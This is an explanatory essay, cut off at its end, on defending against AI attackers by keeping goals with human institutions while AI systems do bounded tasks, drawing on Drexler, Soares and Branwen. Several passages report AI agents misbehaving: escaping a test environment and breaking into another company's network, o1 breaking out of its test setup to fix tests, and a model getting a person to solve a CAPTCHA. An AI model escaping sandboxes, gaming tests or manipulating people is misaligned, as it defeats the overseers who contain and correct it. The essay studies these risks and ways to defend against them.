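# Can Human Institutions Supply the Goals of Defence While AI Performs Only Bounded Tasks?

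## What does it mean for a defence to have goals, and where can they sit?

Defence against an AI adversary means finding, containing and stopping an AI system that attacks computers, companies or public services. Most computer defence today handles one incident at a time. A company discovers an intruder, an incident response team contains and removes it, and everyone goes back to other work. A capable AI attacker would strain this routine because it could plan ahead, return after each defeat and attack many organisations at once, so defenders would need goals that last as long as the attacker's.

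Somebody or something has to hold those aims. A defensive AI system could have a standing aim of its own, but people would then have a second powerful system to keep under control. Under the rival proposal, people and institutions (national security agencies, response teams, coordination bodies) hold the aims, and AI systems do only bounded tasks. A bounded task has set inputs, permitted actions and an end point, after which the system pursues nothing further.

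The question grew out of a debate about comprehensive AI services, a model of advanced AI that the engineer Eric Drexler set out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In this model, many AI systems each perform particular tasks for clients, including building more AI systems, until together they can do nearly everything a general intelligence could. AI agents are one kind of product among others, and the model does not require a single agent with its own aims at the centre.

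### An attack that crosses three organisations

Suppose an AI-run attack starts at a firm that makes scheduling software. The attacker hides a backdoor in a routine update. A hospital installs the update, and within days the attacker has the passwords of a maintenance contractor that also works for the regional power company. A few weeks later, the attacker is inside the power company's network. Each organisation has seen only signs too minor to alert its chief executive. The software firm has seen one odd change in its code, the hospital a few strange logins, and the power company a contractor account active at three in the morning.

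Much of this has already happened in attacks carried out by people. In June 2017 the destructive program NotPetya spread around the world from M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax accounting package whose maker the attackers had compromised, according to an alert from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Lawfare reports that it struck two hospitals and 78 other medical facilities of one health system in Pennsylvania. It probably reached them through another supplier, Nuance. A month later, Nuance had brought only 75 percent of its clients back online, TechTarget reported.

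The US Department of Justice later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and over attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016. The 2015 attack left nearly 230,000 people without electricity, according to CyberScoop. The grid attacks were separate operations with different malware, so the parallel is loose. But if the charges are right, a group that worked together for years caused both the blackout and the harm to the hospitals, and a defender who looked at either event alone would have missed that connection.

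### Goal-directedness, persistence and integration

Goal-directedness is a system's tendency to choose actions because they bring about some outcome, and to change those actions when they fail to achieve it. The second half of this definition matters most. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formally defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it.

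Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can choose to go left or right, but because of ice it ends up on the side it chose only 75 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3, so the mouse chooses right. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1 and the mouse learns this, the two figures swap and the mouse chooses left. A clockwork toy that always rolled right would match the mouse's choice in the first case but would still roll right in the second.

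Much automated security resembles the clockwork toy. A rule that blocks the attacker's internet address works until the attacker changes address, and then keeps blocking the old one. A response team behaves like the mouse when it sees the block failing and resets the contractor's passwords instead.

Goal-directedness has no agreed definition. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) described it roughly as the persistent pursuit of a goal, but noted that nobody had defined it well, which made the evidence hard to assess. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) treat it as one of seven capacities that make up agency, including planning and learning, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. The definition used here requires no beliefs or desires, so it can apply to both a program and a government agency, though whether an agency truly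 has goals is a separate question.

Persistence is keeping an aim and the relevant memory through time, setbacks and changes of staff. Security professionals already use the word for attackers. The official US definition of an *advanced persistent threat*, published by the standards institute NIST, describes an adversary with expertise and resources that pursues its objectives repeatedly over an extended period, adapts to the defender's resistance and is determined to keep up the effort. A defence needs persistence too. Suppose the hospital's team removes the intruder in March and closes the case, and the one analyst who had doubts about the contractor takes another job in May. When the attacker comes back through the same contractor in July, the hospital has to start from nothing against an attacker that still has everything it learned in March.

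Integration is joining information and action from different fields or organisations so that they serve one aim. Joining information is the more familiar half. Only someone who can see the code change, the logins and the contractor account together will recognise them as one attack. Joining action matters as much. If the hospital wipes its machines as soon as it finds an intrusion, it may destroy evidence the power company needs and prompt the attacker to hurry. If each organisation cleans its own network on its own schedule, the attacker can re-enter each one from a neighbour that has not finished, and three diligent teams could repeat this indefinitely without removing the attacker.

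Strength in one of these respects does not make up for the lack of another. A shared, carefully kept archive of every past attack is persistent and integrated, but it won't stop a new attack unless someone acts on it and changes tactics that fail. Adapting also depends on information. The mouse changes direction only if it learns that the cheese has moved, and a power company that has never heard about the hospital cannot adapt to what happened there, however determined it is.

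### Agents and bounded tasks

Researchers use the term "AI agent" loosely. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, including many household appliances. A 2023 definition is much narrower, covering only systems whose actions consistently contribute to goals over an extended period without anyone having specified their behaviour in advance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead describe agents along four dimensions: autonomy (acting without outside direction or control), efficacy, goal complexity and generality. A system can be high on one dimension and low on another, so a very capable system need not be very autonomous.

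A bounded task limits what a system is asked to do, regardless of what it is able to do. Drexler lists the usual bounds on an engineering objective as purpose, scope of action, allocated resources and permissible side-effects. The hospital, for example, might give a system ninety days of login records and ask it to list the accounts whose behaviour changed after the update, with evidence for each, using no more than two hours of computing time and altering nothing. The system stops when the list is done, and its task does not include making sure that anyone reads it.

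Drexler uses translation to argue that a highly intelligent system can still keep to a bounded task. The system takes in text and produces a translation, and the task is then over. A better translator needs to know more about the world, including history, chemistry and what motivates people, but that knowledge doesn't enlarge the task. Drexler relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, a highly intelligent system can have a goal that takes only a second to complete. Bostrom also argued that a wide range of goals would lead an AI system to protect itself and gather resources. Drexler accepts this for goals that extend into the indefinite future, but a system whose only goal is to translate one sentence gains nothing by surviving after it has finished.

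The argument is sound for translation, and reviewing login records is a similar job. Keeping an attacker out of a power company is different because the task has no natural end, every failure calls for another attempt, and an opponent is working to make it fail. Drexler leaves open how many tasks resemble translation, and he warns against giving a learning system unrestricted internet access and the objective of maximising the money that flows into certain accounts. Whether work is bounded therefore depends on how people frame it and limit the system's access, so the same model might do bounded work for one client and unbounded work for another.

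This has become more pressing since 2019. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a later commentary, points out that the report neglected foundation models, which are large general models trained once and then used for many tasks. After reading the report, the commentary's author had pictured a separate model trained from scratch for each task in the economy. A log-reading model of that kind would be harmless partly because it knew only about logs. The model that reads the hospital's logs today may also be able to write malware, so the limits have to be set through its inputs, permissions and stopping point.

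A bounded task need not be short or simple. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) describes how current agents call tools, revise their plans and check their progress until they judge a delegated task complete. Their behaviour within the task is goal-directed. Ferreira distinguishes a system like this, which performs a single bounded task on request, from one that acts under a standing mandate and decides for itself when something needs doing. For defence, this distinction is more useful than whether the task is short or simple. An AI agent can do a bounded task, provided that it has no goal left to pursue when the task is over.

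### Four questions for locating a goal

Organisation charts are a poor guide to where a goal sits, and so is the amount of computing involved. Four questions do better:

- Who sets the aim?
- Who remembers it between episodes?
- Who notices failure and changes course?
- Who can call it off?

| | Sets the aim | Remembers it | Notices failure, changes course | Can call it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
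| Thermostat | Householder | Device stores one number | Householder or designer | Householder |
| Missile-defence battery | Government and commanders | Standing orders, staff | Machine within an engagement; staff between them | Crew, if there is time |
| Police force | Legislature, chief officers | Files, training, colleagues | Detectives, supervisors | Chiefs, courts, legislature |
| Autonomous AI agent | Usually a person, once | The agent's own memory | The agent | Whoever can revoke its authority or shut it down |

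Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat alone as an agent, even though it switches the heater on whenever the room gets cold. If the heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on, and the room would keep getting colder. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) likewise classes the thermostat as purely reactive, with any model of heating implicit in its design.

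For the missile battery, the answer to the third question depends on the timescale. An interceptor corrects its own flight as the target moves, and a crew can set some batteries to fire without further approval because the warning time is so short. This is pre-authorised action, in which people approve a response in advance and the machine carries it out at once when stated conditions are met. But if the enemy switches to cheap drones and the battery spends costly interceptors on them until it runs out, staff officers, not the battery, have to see that the plan is failing and make another one. Failure of the plan matters more than failure of a single shot in determining where the goal sits. The battery also shows a weakness in the fourth answer, since a right to stop the machine is of little use if the engagement is over before anyone can exercise it.

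In a police force, the goals sit with people or with the offices they fill. No single officer holds the whole aim, and a murder inquiry can continue after the detective who opened it has left the force. Chai and Railton allow that an organised group can be made up of agents and also be capable of agency itself. Of the four cases, the police force is the closest to what the proposal asks of a defence, but police investigations can be slow.

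The autonomous agent is the troubling case, because persistence and goal-directedness both move into the machine even though a person gives the original instruction. Suppose a power company tells an AI agent to keep intruders out, and gives it tools, a memory and no end date. A person chose that aim, which is still the normal arrangement. Chai and Railton observe that people mostly set the goals of today's AI systems, and the systems are free only in their sub-goals and plans. But this agent keeps the aim in its own notes from one night to the next, and it judges whether last night's measures worked and what to try instead.

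The power to call off an agent may also be split between parties. Ferreira distinguishes the mandate, which is the authority to act on someone's behalf and which that person can revoke, from ownership, which includes the practical power to shut the system down. The power company could withdraw its permission but still depend on the vendor to switch the agent off, because the agent runs on the vendor's machines.

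### The unified AI adversary

Much of the worry about defending through institutions assumes that the attacker is a unified AI adversary, meaning one AI system, or many copies of it, pursuing a single aim with shared information. The adversary itself is the answer to all four questions, except perhaps the question of who first set the aim.

The adversary in this picture usually has four advantages. It can copy itself, so it can work at the software firm, the hospital and the power company simultaneously. Its copies share a memory, so the others can immediately use what one learns about the contractor's passwords. They have one aim, so none of them holds out for a better deal or protects its own budget. And none needs permission, whereas the hospital may have to consult its lawyers before it shows anyone a patient system's logs. The picture assumes that the attacker has almost no coordination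 overhead, which is the time and effort organisations spend, and the errors they make, when they must inform, persuade and wait for one another.

Some of this follows from the nature of software. Drexler contrasts organisms, which are born and pass on skills by teaching, with engineered systems, where a new instance is a file download and a skill transfers when someone copies the model. The rest is an assumption that needs testing. Drexler disputes treating many AI systems as a single agent, because rational agents that interact need not serve any common goal, and an outsider can deal with one of them and not another. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he calls the idea of a unified AI entity a legacy narrative, but accepts that people may build such entities and that systems which persistently pursued unbounded goals would tend to seek resources and preserve themselves.

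Drexler's objection is strong against the idea that all capable AI systems would join forces, but weak against a single system that has copied itself. He lists conditions that make it easier for AI systems to collude, including small numbers, similar histories and shared objectives, and he recommends that builders choose the opposite. A defender assembling a set of AI tools can follow that advice. An attacker made of copies of one model has good reason not to, and it starts out with the similarity that Drexler wants builders to avoid.

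Even copies of the same model have to work to stay coordinated. They need a channel to share what they find, and a defender might detect any message they send. If someone cuts the hospital's connection, the copy inside has only its last instructions to go on. Copies are also likely to share the model's blind spots, so a decoy that fools the copy at the software firm has a good chance of fooling the one at the power company.

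## How would people hold the goals while AI does bounded tasks?

Drexler bases his case for leaving the goals with people on the difference between tactics and strategy. Tactics are the quick moves within a fight, such as steering an interceptor or cutting off a suspicious login. Strategy is the choice of what to protect, what to give up and what to do if the plan fails. Drexler expects competition to push people into handing tactics to machines, because a missile crew or trading firm that relies on human reaction times will lose to one that doesn't. He sees much less pressure to hand over strategy, because strategic mistakes do more damage, there is usually time to think, and the criteria for success may be unclear.

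Drexler mainly argues that a system able to make excellent decisions could instead offer excellent options for a person to choose from. The person would get most of the benefit of the system's intelligence and keep the authority to decide. Letting the system choose as well would add risk for little further gain, so Drexler expects senior officials to keep making the choice themselves.

The AI need not recommend one of the options it presents. Drexler suggests applying Pareto criteria, which means dropping any option that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. Suppose the power company asks how to remove an attacker who is using the contractor's account. Cutting the contractor off tonight leaves a 40 percent chance that the attacker has another way in. Cleaning all three organisations' networks together in three days lowers that chance to 10 percent, but the attacker stays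 inside until then. A third plan takes five days and leaves a 15 percent chance. The system can drop the third plan because the second is faster and more likely to keep the attacker out. Choosing between the other two depends on how much three days of exposure matters, which the people responsible for the power supply should decide.

An AI adviser can still manipulate its client. Drexler argues that this depends on what developers optimise the system for. A system rewarded for how events turn out does better by steering the client towards particular choices, while one rewarded for accurately forecasting each option's results gains nothing from which option the client picks. He accepts that competition may still favour systems whose advice is appealing rather than good, and that overseers may in time stop choosing and take the first option on the list.

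### Pre-authorised action

Even a short list of options takes a person a minute or two to read, and an attacker may need only seconds. Drexler proposes making the decision long before the action. His example is US nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades and which provides for swift, overwhelming counterstrikes. The deliberation takes years but doesn't slow the response, because it is finished before the response is needed.

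The missile-defence battery that fires without further approval is a better example of pre-authorised action than the nuclear strike. A US president would still have to order the strike, choosing within minutes from plans that other people had prepared. That is closer to another of Drexler's suggestions, that an official under time pressure could scan a menu of good options and make a gut choice.

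In computer defence, a pre-authorisation would need at least a condition, an action, a limit and somebody who can undo it. The power company might approve a rule that lets the system suspend a contractor account for four hours if the account opens a session on the control network outside agreed maintenance hours, from a device the company has never seen. The system would also alert the shift supervisor, who could restore the account. It would not be allowed to extend the suspension or act on the equipment that runs the grid. The rule would lapse after six months unless the company renewed it.

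Most of the deliberation is about which actions to approve. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged session is hostile, *H* the harm that a suspension prevents if the session is hostile, and *C* the cost of suspending an innocent user. Suspending the session is better than waiting when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*). If a wrongful suspension costs £2,000 in delayed maintenance and a real intruder would do £1 million of damage, the threshold is about 0.2 percent, so the company should act on quite weak evidence.

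The calculation is different for disconnecting the hospital from all outside networks. If disconnecting costs £500,000 in a false alarm and saves £1 million in a real attack, an attack has to be at least one-third likely before disconnection makes sense. The hospital also has to decide how much weight to give a delayed operation, which no formula will settle. Its managers can debate that for months beforehand, but they won't have time during an attack.

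Rules written in advance are weaker against an attacker that adapts. It can learn the condition and log in during maintenance hours, or trigger the rule on purpose to lock out the contractor on the night the company needs repairs. To handle surprises, Drexler suggests that strategies approved by people could grant great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances. That would help, but permission to do whatever seems necessary in an emergency comes close to giving the machine a standing aim. Pre-authorisation keeps the goal with people only if the conditions and limits are specific.

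### Preparing the defences in advance

How well a quick response works depends on the defences already in place. Drexler's 2019 report sketches a world that could coexist with hostile superintelligent agents because it had prepared for them. The preparation starts with a contest between AI systems, in which a red team devises attacks and a blue team devises defences until the defences win by a wide margin. The simulations let the attackers use methods that may not exist yet, but give the defenders far more resources. For the scheduling software, the red team might try thousands of ways to hide a backdoor in an update while the blue team designs checks to catch them.

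Defenders then deploy the winning designs before any real attack. They also maintain enough surveillance to set a reliable upper limit on what an untrustworthy actor could physically do, and apply security measures strong enough to block threats within that limit. Drexler notes that crude measures might require harsh restrictions on everyone's resources, and hopes that better designs would allow milder restrictions. He describes this as an abstract sketch and leaves open how it could be achieved politically.

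The defenders' great advantage in this picture is resources. Drexler argues that security systems could have an arbitrarily large lead in analysis, planning, intelligence and equipment. He builds on Bostrom, who defines a "superpower" as an ability that substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. By that definition, an AI system that can find any flaw in the hospital's software has a superpower only if nobody else can do the same. If the software's maker has already run an equally good system over the code and fixed the flaws it found, the attacker's skill is much less useful.

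Drexler (2024) extends the point about resources in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, where he suggests that defenders who could build vastly more than their opponents might win through volume alone. He thinks strategists' common question of whether a technology favours attack or defence is misleading because it assumes that both sides deploy on a similar scale.

This argument is more convincing for missiles than for computers. Drexler's sketch is about physical security, and a weapons factory needs materials and space that an inspector can look for. An AI model can run on rented servers, so it is much harder to set an upper limit on what a hidden attacker can do. Operating at a large scale also helps less, because a national agency with a million AI analysts can't protect the hospital's unpatched machines unless the hospital gives it access. Drexler points out that some operating systems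 already have mathematical proofs of security, which he calls unhackable guarantees. Such proofs could rule out many kinds of attack, but the attacker in the running example enters the power company with a contractor's real password, which even a perfectly secure operating system would accept.

### How the premises look in December 2026

The 2019 argument assumes that strong AI services arrive before rogue agents, that defenders can prepare unopposed, and that defenders rarely face surprises that require changing strategy faster than humans can.

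Drexler expected services to come first because developers would automate AI research piece by piece, producing useful tools well before anyone had to build a powerful agent. *Book Review*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, summarised the hope in his report that by the time someone built a dangerous agent, as someone eventually would, AI anomaly detectors and strategic planners would help people contain it.

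Useful services came first, but agents followed closely and use the same models. Developers can now turn a general model into an agent mostly by adding tools, a memory and a program that keeps calling it. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the increasing deployment and capabilities of autonomous agents among the key developments of the past year. Some agents have already escaped supervision. According to the essay *on the loose*, OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in an internal testing environment in 2026, reached the internet and got into the networks of the AI company Hugging Face without any person's knowledge or approval.

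The agents' weights, the numbers that make up the model, stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout, so as a last resort somebody could have tracked down the hardware. A rogue agent that had copied itself to machines outside its developer's control would be much harder to stop. The premise has therefore failed for agents that escape supervision, but the Hugging Face incident does not refute it for agents that can survive without their developer.

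Unopposed preparation looks weakest. Human attackers are already at work, as the NotPetya charges show, and they can use AI too. Defenders sometimes get a head start, but it may be short. In April 2026, the essay *Mythos and "New Sages Unrivalled"* reported that Anthropic had held Claude Mythos, a model that could damage critical infrastructure in any country, for about six weeks. It forecast that two or three American companies would have similar models within another six weeks, and that adversaries of the United States might follow soon after. A few months may be enough for the software firm to fix the flaws that such a model finds, but the hospital could need years to replace equipment that no longer receives updates.

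The assumption about surprises has held up best, though on little evidence. Drexler means events that force people to rethink their whole strategy faster than they can. The Hugging Face intrusion was a surprise, but the urgent work in such a case is to find the agents and cut off their access, which a response team can plan for. Drexler also made the claim mainly about futures in which leaders already make good use of superintelligent advice. A government that had never considered a joint attack on hospitals and the grid would face more surprises than one that had rehearsed it.

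So defenders can't count on overwhelming an attacker with resources they built up in peacetime. They will probably have to work with patchy defences during attacks, which makes it more important how they divide the work between people and AI systems.

### The open agency model

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) describes this division of work between people and AI, and contrasts it with the unitary agent, a single system that holds its own goals, makes plans that may be hidden from others, and acts on them. An open agency divides this work among separate roles, much as a large organisation does.

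People give generative models a goal as a prompt, and the models propose many different plans, most of which are thrown away. A person can change the goal by writing a different prompt, whereas an agent with a goal of its own might resist the change. The plans also have to be explicit enough for other systems to carry out, which makes them easier for people to read. Drexler suggests rejecting plans that come with a poor explanation. A clear explanation can still be dishonest, so somebody has to check it.

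Other models act as critics, looking for faults in the plans and comparing their costs and risks. Drexler wants the critics to be diverse and independent, so that a mistake one critic misses has a good chance of being obvious to another.

The 2023 text says little about who chooses the plan, only that independent evaluation helps to select it. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler gives the choice to humans, with AI systems advising them on problems and trade-offs. Choosing the plan is the most important role for keeping goals with people, because if a model did it, the people who wrote the original prompt would have little left to decide.

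Task-oriented agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget. Separate systems then audit the results, and people revise the plan if the audit shows it isn't working. Small steps limit the damage any one error can do before somebody notices it.

One very capable model could in principle fill all of these roles, with each copy given its own instructions, inputs and permissions. That would be cheap, but a critic built from the same model as the planner may well miss the same flaw. As safeguards, Drexler proposes giving the components opposing roles, training them differently and restricting how they communicate. Defenders who want those safeguards will have to pay for more than one model.

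Drexler thinks an open agency suits long projects that need many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug, but that a unitary agent can be efficient and harmless for narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as driving a car. Cyber defence includes both kinds of work. Rebuilding the hospital's network is a long project with many specialists, while chasing an intruder through it is more like driving. A fast agent can do the chasing within limits that people have approved in advance, while the open agency's slower roles continue around it. Some critics doubt that defence divides neatly into these two kinds of work, and Drexler concedes that making catastrophic goals impossible to achieve may require a level of human coordination that is hard to reach.

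### What changed in the later essays

In 2023 Drexler could point out that large language models were not goal-seeking agents. Since then, companies have built many agents from them, and he has adjusted the argument in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025), he describes current systems as having "responsive agency", meaning that they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role. He sees no reason for a drive to survive to appear by default, because developers select models for how well they perform tasks, whereas evolution selected animals for survival.

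He does allow that such behaviour can appear in other ways. Models learn from text by and about people who want to live and gain power, and may imitate those people. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and economic pressure could also produce systems that pursue goals of their own. This concession is important for a defender such as the hospital, which can't assume that its log-reading system will stay within its task just because nobody gave it a wider aim.

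The same essay renames the division of roles "Structured Agency Architecture". Drexler writes that it deals with some failures, reduces others and leaves some unaddressed. He also says he has not provided detailed designs for organisations of different sizes. A national agency would need such a design before it could adopt the idea.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler argues that people can use AI systems smarter than themselves for safety work without having to trust them. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* explains that the reliability comes from a structure in which no single component is critical, so the AI systems that do the checking can be as capable as the ones they check. Drexler compares this to spacecraft that reached the Moon although nobody involved understood the whole project. The comparison is fair for complexity, but those missions didn't have to withstand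 an attacker, who would look for the weakest role and concentrate on it.

The essays also call for less early preparation. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler accepts that governments will probably keep competing over AI for now. He wants analysts to have plans ready for a late switch to defensive systems that rival powers deploy together and can verify. He expects AI to make it possible to design and build such systems very quickly, and thinks a transition that might credibly take years could be shortened to months. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds that this planning can begin without the support of political leaders.

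A plan prepared in advance costs much less than a finished defence, and small groups can write one while governments are still arguing. But the switch depends on being able to build quickly, even in places like the hospital, with its old equipment and limited budget. An online commentary, *how and why to read drexler on ai*, lists other matters that Drexler leaves underexplored, including when people might still want agents. Defenders are likely to want them most during an attack, when a tired response team would gladly tell a capable system to keep the intruder out and let it work out the details.

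### The attack on three organisations, step by step

Drexler writes about these roles in general terms. For the attack that began at the scheduling software firm, one allocation in the spirit of his model would look like this:

| Step | Who holds the aim | What the AI system receives | What it produces | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the update | Software firm's security team | Old and new code, list of approved changes | Changes that nobody approved | Whether to release, withdraw or report |
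| Review the logins | Hospital's response team | Ninety days of login records | Accounts that changed behaviour, with evidence | Whether to open a case and tell others |
| Suspend the contractor account | Power company's security chief | Live session data and the approved rule | A four-hour suspension and an alert | The rule, months earlier; whether to restore access |
| Connect the reports | National coordination body | Reports from all three organisations | Possible links, with evidence for and against | Whether to treat them as one attack |
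| Propose and criticise plans | National coordination body | Case file, deadlines, services that must keep running | Several plans, each with another system's objections | Which plan to follow |
| Remove the intruder | The three response teams | Approved list of accounts and machines, a time window | Completed changes and a full log | When to start and when to stop |
| Audit the result | National security agency | Change logs and fresh records from each network | Discrepancies and signs of a remaining intruder | Whether to close the case or revise the plan |
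| Watch for a return | National coordination body | Case file and each week's new reports | Matches with the old attack | Whether to reopen the case |

The first three steps can happen separately, and each organisation has its own reasons to carry them out. Nobody holds the joint aim of removing this attacker from all three networks until the coordination body connects the reports.

Connecting the reports also requires the hospital to share records that its lawyers would rather keep private. *defense favoured coordination design sketches* suggests that a sufficiently secure AI system could act as a trusted intermediary, letting groups use sensitive information together without disclosing it more widely. The hospital and the power company could both submit their login records, and the system would report only that the same contractor account behaved oddly in both places. It would then delete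 its copies. The two organisations would have to agree beforehand on what the system may reveal, and each would need good reason to believe that the system keeps to the agreement.

The division of work is easiest to see in the choice of plan. Suppose the planning system proposes a quick clean-up tonight or a joint one on Saturday. An AI critic flags that Saturday's plan would take the hospital's scheduling system offline for six hours, when the hospital has said it can manage four. An official at the coordination body asks for a revision, and the planner produces a version that does the work in two stages. The official then has to get the hospital and the power company to agree. Neither AI system can order the plan to start, and the agents that will reset the passwords don't yet have permission to change anything.

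The auditing system would repeat the clean-up agents' mistakes if it read only their summary, so it gets new login records straight from each network and compares them with the log of changes. If the log shows that an agent disabled an account on Saturday but the records show the account in use on Sunday, the clean-up has failed, even if the agents reported success.

The weekly watch comes closest to giving a machine a standing goal. A system that searched every week and kept its own notes on what to look for next would gradually take over the coordination body's role of keeping the case. To prevent this, staff can start each search as a new task, using a case file that they maintain and can read. The system may suggest additions to the file, but a person has to accept them. Anyone who wants to know what the defence has recorded about the attacker can then open the file, and the search stops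 if the coordination body decides not to renew it.

Suppose the attacker comes back in July through a different contractor. The weekly search matches the new intruder's unusual sequence of commands to the one used in March. A duty officer reopens the case, adds the failed March plan to the file and asks for new proposals. The AI systems that worked on that plan have no reason to defend it, because their tasks ended months ago. But for the same reason, if the duty officer is on holiday and nobody else reads the match, no AI system will follow it up.

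## Can defence be divided this way and still work?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) that dividing AI into services doesn't escape the danger. He addressed the argument to an imaginary version of Drexler and warned readers that he might be misrepresenting the real one. In his view, either the separate services miss "the heart of intelligence" and are too weak to matter, or one of them contains enough of it to bring back the whole alignment problem of getting a capable AI system to do what people intend.

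In the power company's case, the dilemma is that its planning system is either too weak to counter the attacker or capable enough to be dangerous itself. The argument depends on several claims, some of which apply to defence better than others.

A system that reads login records could get an intruder out of a hospital's network, though it won't end the period in which somebody else's AI could destroy the world. Soares was judging weak services against that enormous task when he claimed they would be irrelevant.

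Soares also assumes that the hardest work needs general ability, and he is probably right. *Book Review* gives the example of planning a defence against nuclear attack, which has few past cases to learn from and needs common sense drawn from many subjects. Defending against an attack that spreads through a hospital into a power grid is a similar problem. Drexler accepts that some services will need broad knowledge and the ability to learn as they go, but he doesn't think this makes them agents. Today's defenders use general models anyway, so they mostly face the second half of the dilemma, where the service is capable and possibly dangerous.

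Soares expects danger from what he calls the "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system's abilities spread quickly to many new areas but the good behaviour it learned in training does not. He compares this to how evolution shaped people to have children, but they invented birth control. Other alignment researchers told him they thought such a turn unlikely.

Smaller failures don't require a sudden turn. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Another OpenAI model came up with a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it. Both models were working on their assigned tasks, but they found means that nobody had offered them. The hospital's log reader might likewise use a suspicious account to investigate it, unless the reader's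 permissions prevent this. Neither episode shows a system carrying an aim from one task to the next, which is the danger that bounded tasks are mainly meant to prevent. So a capable service brings back part of the alignment problem, including the risk of a dishonest plan, but probably not all of it.

Drexler would have other AI systems check the plan. Soares considered a related idea, training a second system to report what the first one knows. If the first system suddenly becomes much more capable, he argued, the second either falls behind and can no longer interpret it, or keeps up and needs checking too. This is a serious problem for a critic looking for a trap in a clever plan, but less so for the audit after the clean-up, because a fairly simple program can check whether a disabled account is still in use.

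Finally, Soares expects undivided AI systems to become overwhelmingly powerful before people using separate services can stop them. If he is right about the speed, the proposal fails against that kind of attacker. That still wouldn't make a unified defensive AI a good idea, since Soares thinks nobody knows how to direct one safely. He objects that Drexler avoids the alignment problem instead of solving it, but avoiding it would be enough for a power company as long as that worked.

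### Why tools tend to become agents

Even if a divided defence could work, defenders may not keep it divided. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that people will turn tools that only provide information into agents that also act, because agents perform better.

Keeping people involved in a job limits how much AI can speed it up. If people account for a fraction *h* of the time a job takes, speeding up the AI's part can make the whole job at most 1/*h* times faster. Suppose the hospital's log review takes an hour, half for the AI system's search and half for an analyst to read the results. Even if the search were instant, the review would still take half an hour. As the AI gets faster, the analyst accounts for a larger share of the time, and the temptation to remove the analyst grows.

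Branwen also describes "advanced chess", in which people compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players chose among moves that the programs suggested, much as Drexler wants officials to choose among plans. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now help mainly by preparing openings.

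Chess gives little reason to expect that people can improve on an AI system's tactics during an attack. But chess players agree on what counts as winning, while a hospital and a power company may disagree about whose service to interrupt. An AI system that plans better can't settle that disagreement for them. The work people still do in chess comes before the game, much as pre-authorising defensive actions comes before an attack.

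Branwen's other argument is that agency makes a system more intelligent. A system learns faster when it can choose which data to examine, how long to work on a problem and what to try next. Suppose the hospital has 180 nightly backups, knows that the latest contains a backdoor, and wants to find the earliest one that does. If the backdoor stayed in place once the attacker planted it, an investigator can test a backup near the middle, then keep halving the remaining range, and find the answer within eight tests. Testing eight evenly spaced backups chosen in advance would only narrow the answer to a 20-day range.

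A bounded task can include this kind of choice. The hospital can give a system all 180 backups, permission to test them in any order and a two-hour limit. Cases are harder when the next useful evidence is outside the task, perhaps in the contractor's records. Each time the hospital widens the task to include such evidence, it gets better results and moves closer to having a standing agent.

Branwen also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can match the tool when action doesn't help and beat it when action does. This assumes that the agent has learned when to hold back. The proof also compares only performance, leaving out what happens if the agent has the wrong aim or somebody hijacks it. That omission is important in defence, where an agent with standing access to a power company's network would be a valuable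 target for attackers.

A planning tool might even recommend the change. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool asked for the best plan within its controller's resources may identify the AI system itself as the most useful resource. If the power company asks how to keep intruders out, the best-scoring plan could be to give the planning system permanent access to the network. The system could suggest this without any desire for power, and the plan may well be good by the company's own criteria. The division of work then lasts only if an official is willing to reject the plan with the best score.

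Branwen's prediction that people would build agents has held up well, since companies now sell them widely. For defence, the argument shows that restricting AI to bounded tasks will usually reduce speed or quality, and that defenders will have to decide where the restriction is worth the loss.

### Do defenders need AI that can attack?

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenders should build the kind of systems they fear. Its argument starts from the economics of attacks. Skilled labour used to be scarce, so attackers saved tailored attacks for valuable targets. AI agents can tailor attacks to thousands of targets, and the attacker can still profit when most of them fail. If an attempt costs 50 pence and a success brings in £1,000, the attacker makes money as long as more than one attempt in 2,000 succeeds.

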